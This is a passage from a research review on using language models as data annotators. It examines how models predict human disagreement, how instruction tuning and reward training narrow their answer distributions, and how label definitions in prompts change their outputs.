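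Ni and colleagues' averages only partly support their conclusion that reasoning training harms predictions of disagreement. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the reasoning-trained models had larger errors on divisive items than ordinary models that reasoned step by step, on all five datasets. But they had smaller errors than ordinary models that answered directly on four of the five. The evidence that step-by-step reasoning helps ordinary models is therefore stronger than the evidence that reasoning training does harm.

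To look for an explanation, the team read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, made different predictions. In 85% of them, R1 focused on the guideline and treated it as if everyone would apply it the same way, while V3 took into account how people's backgrounds might affect their answers.

All the large models did poorly on the divisive items. A constant prediction of 50% would have been off by at most about 17 percentage points, because the minority share was always at least a third. The models' errors, averaged across sizes, were between 19 and 29 points. The models were not told that the team had picked divisive items, but errors of this size suggest that they often predicted a clearer majority than there was.

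Larger models were better at predicting the majority's label in 87% of the settings tested, but better at predicting how people split on divisive items in only 57%. In 98% of comparisons, asking a model for a percentage gave a better estimate of that split than sampling ten answers. Sampling, however, was better at finding the majority label.

Ni and colleagues also trained two much smaller models, ModernBERT and DeBERTa, on thousands of items with repeated human labels. The better of the two beat the best large model on eight of the ten sets of items. The large models did better on the other two, random chatbot preferences and divisive hate-speech posts.

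The small models' wins on divisive chatbot preferences may mean little. Their average error there was only 9 to 11 points, but they could have achieved this by predicting about 50% for everything. They had almost no ability to tell which items divided people, with correlations of 0.02 or less. Their advantage on random items from the other four datasets is more convincing. There, the better small model's correlation with human variance was 0.29 to 0.55, compared with 0.18 to 0.46 for the best large model.

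*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models also did poorly at reproducing how much people's answers vary. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two open models each labelled 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times, choosing from 28 categories. The spread of the models' answers correlated at only 0.20 to 0.24 with the spread of people's answers. A small model trained on human labels from the same collection reached 0.47, although its training data may have included some of the test comments. The large models might also have done better if the team had asked for percentages instead of sampling answers.

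Models can misrepresent human disagreement without favouring the most common answer. In this test, "neutral" was the most common human label, but three of the four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, chose it less often than people did. They overused "disapproval" by 16 to 27 percentage points.

### Estimating a group's average view

*From Fallback to Frontline* makes a stronger case for model annotators by giving them a different task. The model estimates what percentage of a group, such as women, would call a comment toxic, rather than giving its own judgment of the comment. One woman's answer is also an estimate of this percentage, but a very rough one, since it can only be yes or no.

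The paper compares people and models using the error formula introduced earlier, b² + γV + (1 − γ)V/n. If each estimate is f + b + rᵢ, where f is the true share and rᵢ is a remainder with mean zero and variance V, the last two terms are the variance of the average remainder:

(1/n²) × [nV + n(n − 1)γV] = γV + (1 − γ)V/n

because there are n variances and n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different estimates, each with covariance γV.

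If the researchers pick women at random, the women's answers have no lean and no correlation, so b and γ are zero. The variance of a single answer is f(1 − f), and the expected squared error of an average of n answers is f(1 − f)/n. A model usually has some lean, but its estimates barely change from one run to the next. One model estimate is therefore more accurate than the average of n women's answers when its squared lean plus its variance is less than f(1 − f)/n.

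The researchers tested this on 120 online comments. On average, about 55 women, 55 men and 15 non-binary people had judged each comment for themselves. One GPT model estimate of women's views was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels. GPT models were also more accurate than a single person estimating the group's view, even if that person belonged to the group. People tended to underestimate how many others would call a comment toxic.

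A model's estimate does not have to be very precise to match the average of three to five human labels. If 60% of women would call a comment toxic, the average of five women's answers has a typical error of 22 percentage points, and the average of three has a typical error of 28. A model's estimate could be that far off and still do as well. Many datasets have only three to five labels per item, so the model's estimate could be a real improvement on them. The section on correction covers ways to combine such estimates with a human sample.

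People still did better than models in several situations. With enough direct labels, the group's own average becomes more accurate than the model's estimate, because extra labels do not reduce the model's bias. People were also better than some models at recognising certain differences between groups. A model that gives the same percentage for every group can score well when the groups mostly agree, so the researchers checked whether estimates captured the differences. For each comment, they subtracted the estimate for non-binary people from the estimate for men and compared the result with the real difference. People estimating their own group's views achieved a correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.05 to 0.08 for DeepSeek-R1 32B, Qwen3 32B with reasoning and GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort. At low or moderate effort, GPT-5.1 did about as well as people. For differences between women and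 men, no model differed significantly from people.

Models also tended to be less accurate for smaller groups. On a set of chatbot conversations that over 100 people had rated for safety, all 16 models had larger errors for college-educated Black and Latina women than for college-educated people as a whole. Some of this difference may be noise, since a smaller group has fewer raters, which makes its average rating less reliable. But noise can't be the only influence, because several models were more accurate for Generation Z men with at most a high-school education than for Generation Z as a whole.

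Reasoning sometimes made the estimates worse. One comment included the phrase "MEN ARE TRASH", and 89% of non-binary annotators called it toxic. Qwen3 32B reasoned that the comment did not target non-binary people and predicted 42%. The researchers use the term "criterion drift" for cases where the model applies a definition of toxicity instead of estimating how people would respond. In Ni and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-R1's focus on the guidelines looks similar.

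Reasoning lowered both models' estimates for non-binary people, which made Qwen3 8B more accurate and Qwen3 32B less accurate. Without reasoning, Qwen3 8B's average estimate was 79%, well above the true average of 63%, while Qwen3 32B's was already slightly too low, at 61%.

Labels can lose the disagreement within a group even when the estimate of the group's average is perfect. For a single yes-or-no question, the average shows how the group splits. If 60% of women would call a comment toxic, 40% would not. That split disappears when software turns the percentage into a hard label, such as "toxic".

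An average rating can hide disagreement. Suppose half of a group rates a joke 1 out of 5 for offensiveness and the other half rates it 5. A model that estimates the mean as 3 is correct, but nobody in the group gave the joke a 3. If the dataset stores 3 as the label, the total variation distance between that label and the group's ratings is 1, the maximum.

Averages also don't show whether the same people disagree each time. If 40% of a group objects to each of two comments, the objectors could be the same people or mostly different people. If they are the same, hard labels based on the majority leave out their view both times.

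A model could in principle preserve these patterns by answering in the role of many different people. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, tried to steer a model toward a group's views by including demographic information in prompts. Alipour and colleagues report that early attempts to do this for labelling did not improve agreement with the groups. *From Fallback to Frontline* suggests this is because imitating individuals requires information about the full range of views within a group, while estimating the average requires only one number.

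## Does instruction tuning narrow a model's judgements?

The models in the previous section often gave less varied answers than people did, or predicted a clearer majority than there was. Most of them had gone through instruction tuning and later post-training, which could explain this.

Instruction tuning could narrow a model's answers, turning a 60/40 split into 90/10, or shift them, so that a different answer becomes the most likely one. When software stores only the most likely answer as a hard label, only a shift changes that label. Narrowing does change soft labels, as well as hard labels sampled at random from the model's probabilities.

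In most comparisons, tuned models give a narrower range of answers than their base versions when researchers sample from them. But most of the evidence comes from tasks that ask for random choices, opinion surveys and psychology experiments, and very little comes from labelling.

### How rewards sharpen a model's answers

In reinforcement learning, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which helps to preserve what the model learned earlier. For a single prompt, training then tries to maximise

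Σ π(y) × R(y) − β × Σ π(y) × log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y, π(y) is the new probability, R(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model and the starting one.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the optimum. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the derivation adds a multiplier λ for that constraint, then sets the derivative for each answer to zero:

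R(y) − β × (log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

The sign ∝ means the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. With two possible answers, training multiplies the odds between them by exp(reward gap/β).

Suppose the starting model labels a joke "offensive" 60% of the time and "not offensive" 40%. The reward for "offensive" is higher by 1, and β is 0.5. The odds of "offensive" rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × exp(2), or about 11, so the split becomes about 92/8. If β were halved to 0.25, the split would be about 99/1.

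The formula favours the label with the higher reward, whether or not it is the majority label. If "not offensive" had the higher reward, its share would rise from 40% to 83%, and the hard label would change. If the two rewards were equal, the split would stay at 60/40.

However, a reward learned from people's choices can exaggerate a majority even when it measures that majority correctly. Developers commonly train reward models on the assumption that if one answer's reward is higher by g, a share 1/(1 + exp(−g)) of raters will prefer it. If 60% of raters prefer "offensive", g is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At a β of 0.5, this multiplies the starting model's odds by 2.25. If the starting model already matched the raters' 60/40 split, its split becomes 77/23, because the reward adds the majority's lead a second time.

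*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty merely opposes. Without the penalty, the optimum is always to give the highest-rewarded answer, however small its lead. Training may stop well before any optimum, and developers choose different values of β, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

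### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that human raters also favour familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They draw on psychological research which found that people tend to like things they have encountered before and to judge statements as more truthful when they are easy to process.

They write the reward as an answer's true quality plus α × log π₀(y), where π₀ now comes from a base model and serves as a measure of how familiar the text is. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

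π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β)

If α is positive, training raises the old probability to a power above 1. When two answers are equally good, the last factor cancels out and only the power changes their relative probability. If α equals β, the power is 2, and a 60/40 split becomes 69/31. Typicality bias always favours the answer that was already more likely under the base model, whereas a reward gap can favour either. The bias could therefore strengthen a dominant reading that the base model had learned from its training text.

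*Verbalized Sampling* tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more predictable response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with predictability measured by Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a margin of 0.07.

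Equally correct responses can still differ in quality, though. Predictable wording may be clearer, which would give raters good reason to prefer it. The test also compares whole chatbot responses, so it does not show that raters prefer the more expected label for a disputed comment. If raters do share this bias, it is a systematic error that more ratings will not remove.

### Training on one answer per question

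Supervised tuning can also narrow a model's answers, even though it uses no reward. It minimises the average of −log q, where q is the probability that the model gives to the answer in the training data. Suppose 60% of people would call each of a hundred similar jokes offensive. If a developer stores the majority vote for each joke, all hundred are labelled "offensive", and the loss keeps falling as the model's probability for that label approaches 100%. If the developer instead stores one randomly chosen person's answer for each joke, about 60 are labelled "offensive". A model that can't tell the jokes apart then minimises its loss by giving that label a probability of about 60%.

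*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of narrowing in story writing. The team compared base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. Another model described each story by its genre, location and six other attributes, and the team used the entropy of these descriptions to measure variety. As model size increased, variety rose among the base models but generally fell among the tuned ones.

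The released models had different training histories, so Springer and colleagues also ran supervised tuning themselves. The more closely a model fitted the tuning data, the less varied its stories became, and adding tuning examples reduced the variety further. They attribute this to the tuning data covering fewer kinds of story than the pretraining text, and to larger models learning this narrow range more accurately.

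Further training on people's survey answers increased the variety of most models' answers in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026). The study measured variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. A higher chance means less variety, so a 60/40 split scores 52% and a 92/8 split scores 85%. The training used real people's answers to three large surveys and four instruction-tuned models with two to four billion parameters. Before it, answers from three of the four models typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's did. With enough training data, all four came close to the human rate.

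The same team also trained the models on people's solutions to programming problems. Some models started with less variety than people and others with more, but both groups moved toward the human level. The two sets of results are compatible if supervised tuning moves a model's variety toward that of its training answers, whether those answers are narrow or broad.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the model's match rate can differ from the human one by at most the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human distribution to the model's. So a model that predicts the full distribution of human answers closely enough can't be much narrower than people.

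With too little data, random error can cause some narrowing. Suppose the true split is 60/40, and two training runs produce models with splits of 70/30 and 50/50. The splits average to 60/40, but the models' match rates are 58% and 50%, which average 54%, above the true 52%. Systematic errors can add to this effect or outweigh it, so a small training set can leave a model too narrow or too varied.

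### Base models against their tuned versions

The most detailed comparison is by Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They gave models a target distribution, such as 70% A and 30% B, and asked for a single answer drawn from it. They repeated the request 200 times and measured the total variation distance between the answers and the target. The five targets were a fair coin, the 70/30 split, and three spreads over five options, one even and two uneven.

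In all three model families, the tuned version was further from the targets on average than the base version. The average distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. On the 70/30 target, the tuned Mistral and Qwen models both had a distance of 0.30, the same as a model that always answered A would have. The tuned Llama model was closer to this target than its base version, with a distance of 0.02 compared with 0.15. All three base models did poorly on both uneven five-option targets.

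Mistral's public description of its tuning mentions supervised training but not reinforcement learning from human feedback. If that description is complete, a model's judgements can narrow without training on a reward.

The developers of OLMo-2 released a checkpoint from each stage of training, so Jang and colleagues could measure the change after each one. The average distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised tuning, 0.411 after direct preference optimization and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Each stage built on the one before, so these numbers don't show what any stage would have done alone. The pattern may differ in other models. Skobelev and colleagues cite research in which some model families lost most of their variety during supervised tuning and others during direct preference optimization.

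Part of the difference between base and tuned models could have come from the prompts. Base models do not reliably follow bare instructions, so Jang and colleagues gave them three worked examples. The tuned models received the request in their usual chat format, with no examples.

Another experiment removed this difference. The team subtracted each base model's weights from those of its tuned version to isolate the update from tuning. They then added different fractions of that update to the base model, using the same prompt with three examples every time. The table gives the average distance from the targets.

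| Fraction of the tuning update | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B, supervised tuning only | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all instruction tuning | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

The distance increased with the size of the update, apart from a flat start in OLMo-2, and it kept increasing past the point where the developers stopped. The probability of the model's most probable answer also rose, from 0.59 to 0.95 across the full range for Qwen2.5. Since only the weights changed, the prompt can't explain these increases. For Qwen2.5, the gap between the base and tuned models was 0.34 with different prompts and 0.26 with the same prompt, so the difference in prompts accounts for less than a quarter of the original gap.

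Qwen2.5-Coder served as a further control, to test whether any extra training would have the same effect. It started from the same base model and was trained on trillions more tokens that were not instructions. Its average distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203 and far better than the instruction-tuned model's 0.540.

Together, these experiments are good evidence that instruction tuning reduced these models' ability to sample from a stated distribution. The models have seven or eight billion parameters. Jang and colleagues also tested larger tuned models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that each favoured a particular number when asked for a random one from 1 to 100. Without results from the matching base models, we can't tell how much of this bias came from tuning.

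### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%, it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200. GPT-4o therefore used the percentages, but only to identify which answer should be more common.

Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, could not fix this. Temperature divides the difference between the answers' log-probabilities. In GPT-4o that difference was 14.75, while a 70/30 split needs a difference of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The temperature would have to be about 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2.

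Changing the prompt did not help much either when the model gave one answer at a time. The team tried eight such prompts, including some that pointed out the problem or gave a step-by-step procedure, and the average distance stayed between 0.43 and 0.52. In one procedure, the model had to pick a random number and then convert it into an answer, but the numbers it picked were not random. The team used two other prompts to ask GPT-4o for the whole distribution in a single response, as a list of sample answers or a set of probabilities, and the average distance was only 0.03.

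This is a weak test of the model's knowledge, because the model only had to restate a distribution given in the prompt. In a second experiment, the team used 100 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, and did not tell the model how people had answered. GPT-4o first answered each question in the role of 100 different people, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The resulting distribution was 0.46 away from the real one. When the team asked directly how the public would answer, the distance was 0.22. The direct estimates were closer even on the 25 questions where they were worst, at 0.34 compared with 0.49 for the role-played answers.

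The role-played answers hardly varied. For 57% of the person-question pairs the team checked, GPT-4o gave the same answer all 50 times. One real person might do so too, but each description fits many people, who would not all agree. Basing the descriptions on the people who had answered each question did not reduce the error.

The ability to describe a distribution seems to come from pretraining. When Jang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to write lists of answers that matched the five stated targets, the average distance from the targets was about 0.08 for the base version and about 0.06 for the tuned version. Tuning had made the model worse at varying its answers when it gave them one at a time, but not at writing a varied list. The section on correction discusses asking for distributions as a remedy.

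### Psychology experiments and opinion surveys

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) made a much broader comparison in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They collected about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments and measured the probability that models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families gave to each response. In almost every comparison, the base model predicted people's responses better than its tuned version did.

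The differences were consistent but small. On average, instruction tuning made predictions worse by 0.11 standard deviations, and training for reasoning by 0.14. The effect of instruction tuning grew in newer Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 and 0.04 in Qwen2.5 to 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Qwen2.5 changed the most of the three families in Jang and colleagues' sampling test, but its predictions worsened by only 0.04, so a model can lose most of its ability to produce random answers and still predict human responses almost as well as before.

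Binz and colleagues also found that narrowing could not explain the whole effect. If tuning had only made the models more certain, their most likely answers would have stayed the same and matched people's responses as often as before. The match rate changed, so tuning must also have changed some of those answers.

A model that shifts away from human responses is a worse annotator if the aim is to record how people would respond, but it may be a better one for questions that have a right answer, if it stops reproducing people's mistakes. The shift was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning, and people often make mistakes in reasoning experiments. Further training can also bring a model closer to people. Centaur, a model trained on human responses from part of the collection, predicted people's responses in experiments it had not seen better than before the training, by 0.28 standard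 deviations.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) separates two tasks that earlier research often treated as one. In emulation, a model answers as one member of the public, and researchers add up many such answers. In estimation, the model predicts what share of the public would choose each option. The team tested three pairs of base and tuned models on 59 questions about the economy from a Pew survey, both for the public as a whole and for six groups, such as Democrats and Protestants. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real answers.

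| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, tuned | Estimation, base | Estimation, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base models were better at emulation in all three pairs, even though the team raised the tuned models' temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety. The tuned models were better at estimation in the two larger pairs, and the two 7B models were nearly equal. Claude Opus 4.6 made the best estimates, with a distance of 0.142, but Anthropic has not released a base version for comparison.

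Two results suggest that the base models' advantage in emulation came from more than answering more randomly, even though giving every option an equal share would have produced a distance of 0.271, about the same as theirs. On a measure that penalises answers less the closer they are to the right place on an ordered scale, the base models beat equal shares in 20 of 21 comparisons. Their answers also reflected which groups differ most from one another, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.75 with the real pattern, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for the tuned models. The base models made the groups about 30% more alike than they really are, while the tuned models roughly doubled the differences between them.

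That exaggeration is a different problem from favouring the majority. If a tuned model gives nearly every Democrat one answer and nearly every Republican another, the answers may look varied overall even though the disagreement within each party has disappeared.

### Where tuned models do as well or better

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurately models reproduce statistics about the United States population, such as how the rate of diabetes varies with age and income. It compared base and tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and 70B, Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek 7B on 94 tasks. Each tuned model scored at least as well overall as its base version, but results on individual tasks were mixed, and the researchers conclude that tuning made no substantial difference.

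This is evidence against a general loss of knowledge about distributions, and it agrees with the estimation results from Grief-Albert and colleagues. It is weaker evidence against narrowing, partly because of the benchmark's scoring. A model gets zero whether it only matches a crude guess, such as 50% for every group, or does much worse. If the base and tuned versions both score zero on a task, the benchmark can't show whether tuning moved the model further from the truth. Scores were low overall, with the best open model averaging 17 out of 100 on these tasks when the researchers read its answer probabilities and 33 when they asked it for a percentage.

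Plečko and colleagues also tried to teach Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B the correct distributions by training them on short stories about people drawn at random from the survey data, but this produced few consistent improvements. Skobelev and colleagues had more success by training models directly on answers to survey questions. The two teams used different models and tests, but the contrast suggests that varied training data may not be enough unless it has the same form as the answers developers want.

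### What is known about labelling

Unlike a request for a random draw, a request for a label may have one correct answer, which an annotator should give every time. Narrowing can help in that case. In the earlier example, a model that sampled the right label 60% of the time would do so 92% of the time after training. But if the base model and the reward both favored the wrong label, the right label's share would fall from 40% to 8%. Asking the model several times would then reveal little doubt, and an error that had been partly random would become almost entirely systematic.

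Tuned models seem to vary less than people when they label. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a system that uses models to imitate human raters, the variance in choosing the better of two responses was 0.34 for people and below 0.2 for single model annotators. Ni and colleagues found that stated percentages had an advantage over sampled answers, which resembles the gap between describing and sampling in Jang and colleagues' experiments. Neither the AlpacaFarm result nor Ni and colleagues' result shows that tuning is the cause, because neither comes from a comparison with base models.

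Dsouza and Kovatchev's study of chatbot replies included base and tuned versions of the same models. The models largely agreed, so tuning had not greatly changed which replies they preferred. But the study inferred these preferences from how predictable each reply was, and if tuning had made the models more certain, the study's rescaling of the "no preference" labels would have hidden some of that increase.

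Spangher, Huang and colleagues tried a more direct comparison in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026). They asked base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B to score texts against 24 criteria, using the same prompts. They then used the scores to predict three human decisions: whether a conference accepted a paper, whether a government agency responded to a public comment on a proposed rule, and which stories readers voted for.

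As a check, they mixed in texts made of shuffled words and required a model to score real texts above shuffled ones at least 80% of the time. Base Gemma did so 47% to 75% of the time, depending on the task, while tuned Gemma did so 81% to 100% of the time. Base Llama passed on two of the three tasks, but it used only the scores 0 and 10. Tuned Llama was not much more informative, since it gave the same score in 67% to 95% of its answers.

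Spangher and colleagues conclude that base models of this size cannot apply a rubric. The tuned Gemma model's scores predicted the human decisions better on all three tasks, but the researchers do not treat this as evidence that tuning changed its judgement. Tuning may mainly have taught it to do the task at all.

The prompts may have put the base models at a disadvantage, since a prompt that suits a tuned model may not suit its base version. The team partly addressed this by rewriting the instructions separately for each model. The tuned versions still predicted the decisions better in five of six comparisons and tied in the sixth. However, these comparisons measure how useful the scores were for prediction, so they don't show whether tuning narrowed the models' judgements by making their scores less varied than those of human judges.

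The same paper includes a test of soft labels with a newer tuned model, Gemma-4-31B. The researchers replaced the model's most likely score on each criterion with an average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. They used both sets of scores to predict which answers on a mathematics forum would win a reward. Averaging raised the chance of ranking a winning answer above a losing one only from 69.2% to 69.6%. The small gain could mean that tuning had removed useful information about uncertainty, but the base model's probabilities might have added just as little.

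Jang and colleagues' method of scaling the tuning update could help to distinguish the effects of learning the task from the narrowing of a model's judgements. Researchers could use it on a model that labels comments many people have already labelled, and find the smallest fraction of the update at which the model can follow the labelling instructions. They could then increase the fraction and measure whether the model's label distribution becomes narrower than the human one, and whether its most likely labels change.

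## Do models apply the labelling rules they are given?

A model's labels depend both on the definition in the prompt and on what the model learned in training about how people use the word. Both lead to the same label on clear cases, so high accuracy on them can't show which one the model used. Researchers can find out by changing only the definition in the prompt and checking which labels change.

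### How much a model's own idea of a concept matters

In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova and colleagues tested nine instruction-tuned models: GPT-4o mini and eight open models with 7 to 671 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. The main experiments used five datasets of online comments with conflicting label definitions. Two of them, from Twitter and Fox News, count only hatred based on identity, such as race or gender. The other three, from social media, a game and a discussion forum, also count ordinary insults.

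Each model labelled 1,000 comments from each dataset. At first, the prompt gave only the name of the concept, such as "toxic" or "hateful". Later prompts added the dataset's definition, labelled examples, both, or a definition from a different dataset.

To measure a model's own idea of a concept, the team asked it to describe in its own words what content qualifies. They then used an encoder, a program that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, to turn this description and the dataset's definition into two lists, u and v. The similarity between them is

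(u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

which reaches 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The team averaged the result over six encoders.

They then added a sixth dataset and compared similarity with accuracy across 54 pairs of model and dataset. Because some datasets are easier than others, they used a partial correlation, which removes the average differences between datasets. The partial correlation was +0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.62), so similarity accounted for about 17% of the variation in accuracy within a dataset (0.41 squared). Models that could reproduce more of the comments from memory were not more accurate. Three measures of memorisation had partial correlations with accuracy between −0.15 and −0.19.

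The correlation stayed positive when the prompt included the dataset's definition, which suggests that the models still relied partly on their own idea of toxicity. But a stronger model may both describe concepts better and label comments more accurately, which could also explain the correlation, because the calculation removed differences between datasets but not between models. Casanova and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

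### Which errors a better prompt corrects

The correct definition raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%. But it changed 11.3% of the labels, so the small gain hides a good deal of movement. With two possible labels, every change either corrects an error or creates one. If x is the percentage of all labels that the definition corrected and y is the percentage that it spoiled, then

x + y = 11.3 and x − y = 1.7

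which gives x = 6.5 and y = 4.8. The models had initially labelled 19.7% of comments wrongly, so the definition corrected about a third of their errors. It also spoiled about 6% of the labels that had been right.

Casanova and colleagues report a correction rate of 34.8%. That figure pools all the later prompts, and at least half of the prompt types included a definition from the wrong dataset, so on its own it is a poor measure of how much good instructions help. However, the calculation above uses only the correct definition and gives nearly the same result.

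The models also stated their confidence in each label. Later prompts corrected 51.8% of the errors that models had made with 60% to 70% confidence, but only 20.8% of those made with over 90% confidence. Repeated attempts did no better in a separate test of six of the models. For each model and dataset, the team took 100 errors and added examples, then the correct definition, then a request to reconsider. After all three steps, the models had corrected 18.7% of the errors, and 8.5% of the high-confidence ones. They could see their earlier answers, which may have encouraged them to repeat themselves.

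Some of the remaining errors may be in the reference labels. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on written annotation guides, points out that these labels can follow conventions that can't be inferred from the guide, so better use of the written definition would not help a model match them. Casanova and colleagues repeated the analysis on a dataset designed to reduce bias against identity groups, and found correction rates of 25% to 38%. This kind of bias is therefore unlikely to explain the low rates, but the result doesn't rule out other faults in the labels.

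Models that were easier to correct were not necessarily better annotators. Mistral Small 24B had the highest correction rate, at 44.2%, but the Twitter definition of hate speech turned 21.0% of its initially correct labels on other datasets into wrong ones. Qwen 2.5 72B had the lowest correction rate, at 27.8%, and the highest accuracy before any definition or example was added.

### What a wrong definition changes

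The next table shows the effect of giving models a definition from another dataset. Casanova and colleagues call a definition narrow if it requires an attack on someone's identity, and broad if it also covers rude or veiled remarks. A negative bias means the models labelled too few comments as toxic.

| Definition in the prompt | Scope | Labels changed | Bias in the share labelled toxic (points) | Average stated confidence |
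|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter hate speech | Narrow | 23.1% | −12.1 | 88.1% |
| Fox News hate speech | Narrow | 17.5% | −7.2 | 90.6% |
| Toxicity in a game (GameTox) | Medium | 15.4% | +0.5 | 86.5% |
| Offensive language | Medium | 10.9% | +5.1 | 89.1% |
| General toxicity | Broad | 9.2% | +8.8 | 85.0% |
| Gaming toxicity | Broad | 13.3% | +13.1 | 88.5% |

This pattern shows that the models did not ignore the definitions. The choice of definition could also have a large effect on accuracy. On the Fox News comments, accuracy ranged from 61.6% with the broad gaming definition to 78.4% with the Twitter definition, which resembles the dataset's own.

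Averaged over datasets, though, the wrong definitions did only modest harm. The worst lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, and accuracy was 0.6 points higher with the Fox News definition than with the correct ones. Casanova and colleagues suggest that what models learned in training limits how much a definition can change their labels.

These averages are weak evidence for that. The average for the Fox News definition excludes the Fox News comments, where that definition would have been correct, and those comments were among the hardest to label. When the prompt gave only the concept's name, six of the models averaged 72% on them and 81% on the other four datasets. In addition, many comments are clearly toxic or clearly harmless under every definition, so a model that followed a wrong definition exactly would still label them correctly.

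Models therefore apply a label more or less readily depending on the definition they are given, but most of their initial errors remain even when the definition is correct.

Stated confidence barely changed, averaging 87.0% with only the concept's name, 88.1% with the correct definition and between 85.0% and 90.6% with the wrong ones. A researcher therefore could not have used it to detect that a definition didn't fit the data. Casanova and colleagues call this a calibration failure, but they also note that the stated confidence may be conditional on the instructions. The second interpretation seems fairer, because the prompt didn't specify which policy the human annotators had followed. Researchers can find a mismatch by testing several definitions on human-labelled items, a method covered in the section on correction.

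All nine models were instruction-tuned, so the study can't show which stage of training determined what they treat as toxic, as Casanova and colleagues acknowledge. It also can't distinguish an inability to apply a definition from caution that developers deliberately trained into the model.

### Newer models and other concepts

Newer models also respond to definitions. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B on six concepts: protest, assassination, terrorism, hate speech, climate contrarianism and fake news. For each concept, they collected four or five competing definitions from published datasets and studies. The models labelled each text as meeting the definition, not meeting it, or lacking the information to decide.

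The researchers took every pair of definitions for a concept and counted how often a model's labels differed between the two. Any change of wording can alter some labels, so they also rephrased definitions without changing the rules and counted those differences. Swapping definitions changed more labels than rephrasing them did, for every concept and every model. On average, swapping changed 2.9% to 61.0% of labels and rephrasing changed 1.4% to 22.2%. Swapping changed 1.8 to 7.0 times as many labels as rephrasing.

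The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, revised its definition of a protest in 2024. Giving models the new definition instead of the 2021 one lowered the share of texts they counted as protests by 1.7 to 8.5 percentage points.

Neither end of the range is typical. The 61.0% figure came from Claude Sonnet 5 on the fake-news task, where the texts were single-sentence claims. Some definitions of fake news require facts about the publisher, which a single sentence doesn't provide. With five of the six fake-news prompts, Sonnet gave nearly every text the same label, so a change of prompt could flip almost every label.

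Hate speech was the least sensitive concept, but few of its labels could have changed. Mamaev and colleagues drew those texts at random from a collection in which, by Casanova and colleagues' count, only 8% of comments are toxic, so most of them would not be hateful under any definition. The result is therefore weak evidence that models have an especially fixed idea of hate speech.

The method counts how many labels change without checking whether they are correct, and a model could respond to a new definition by changing the wrong ones. The models correctly answered 48 or 49 out of 50 questions about what the definitions of protest and assassination required, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the results, at least for those two terms.

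### When the definition contradicts the label's name

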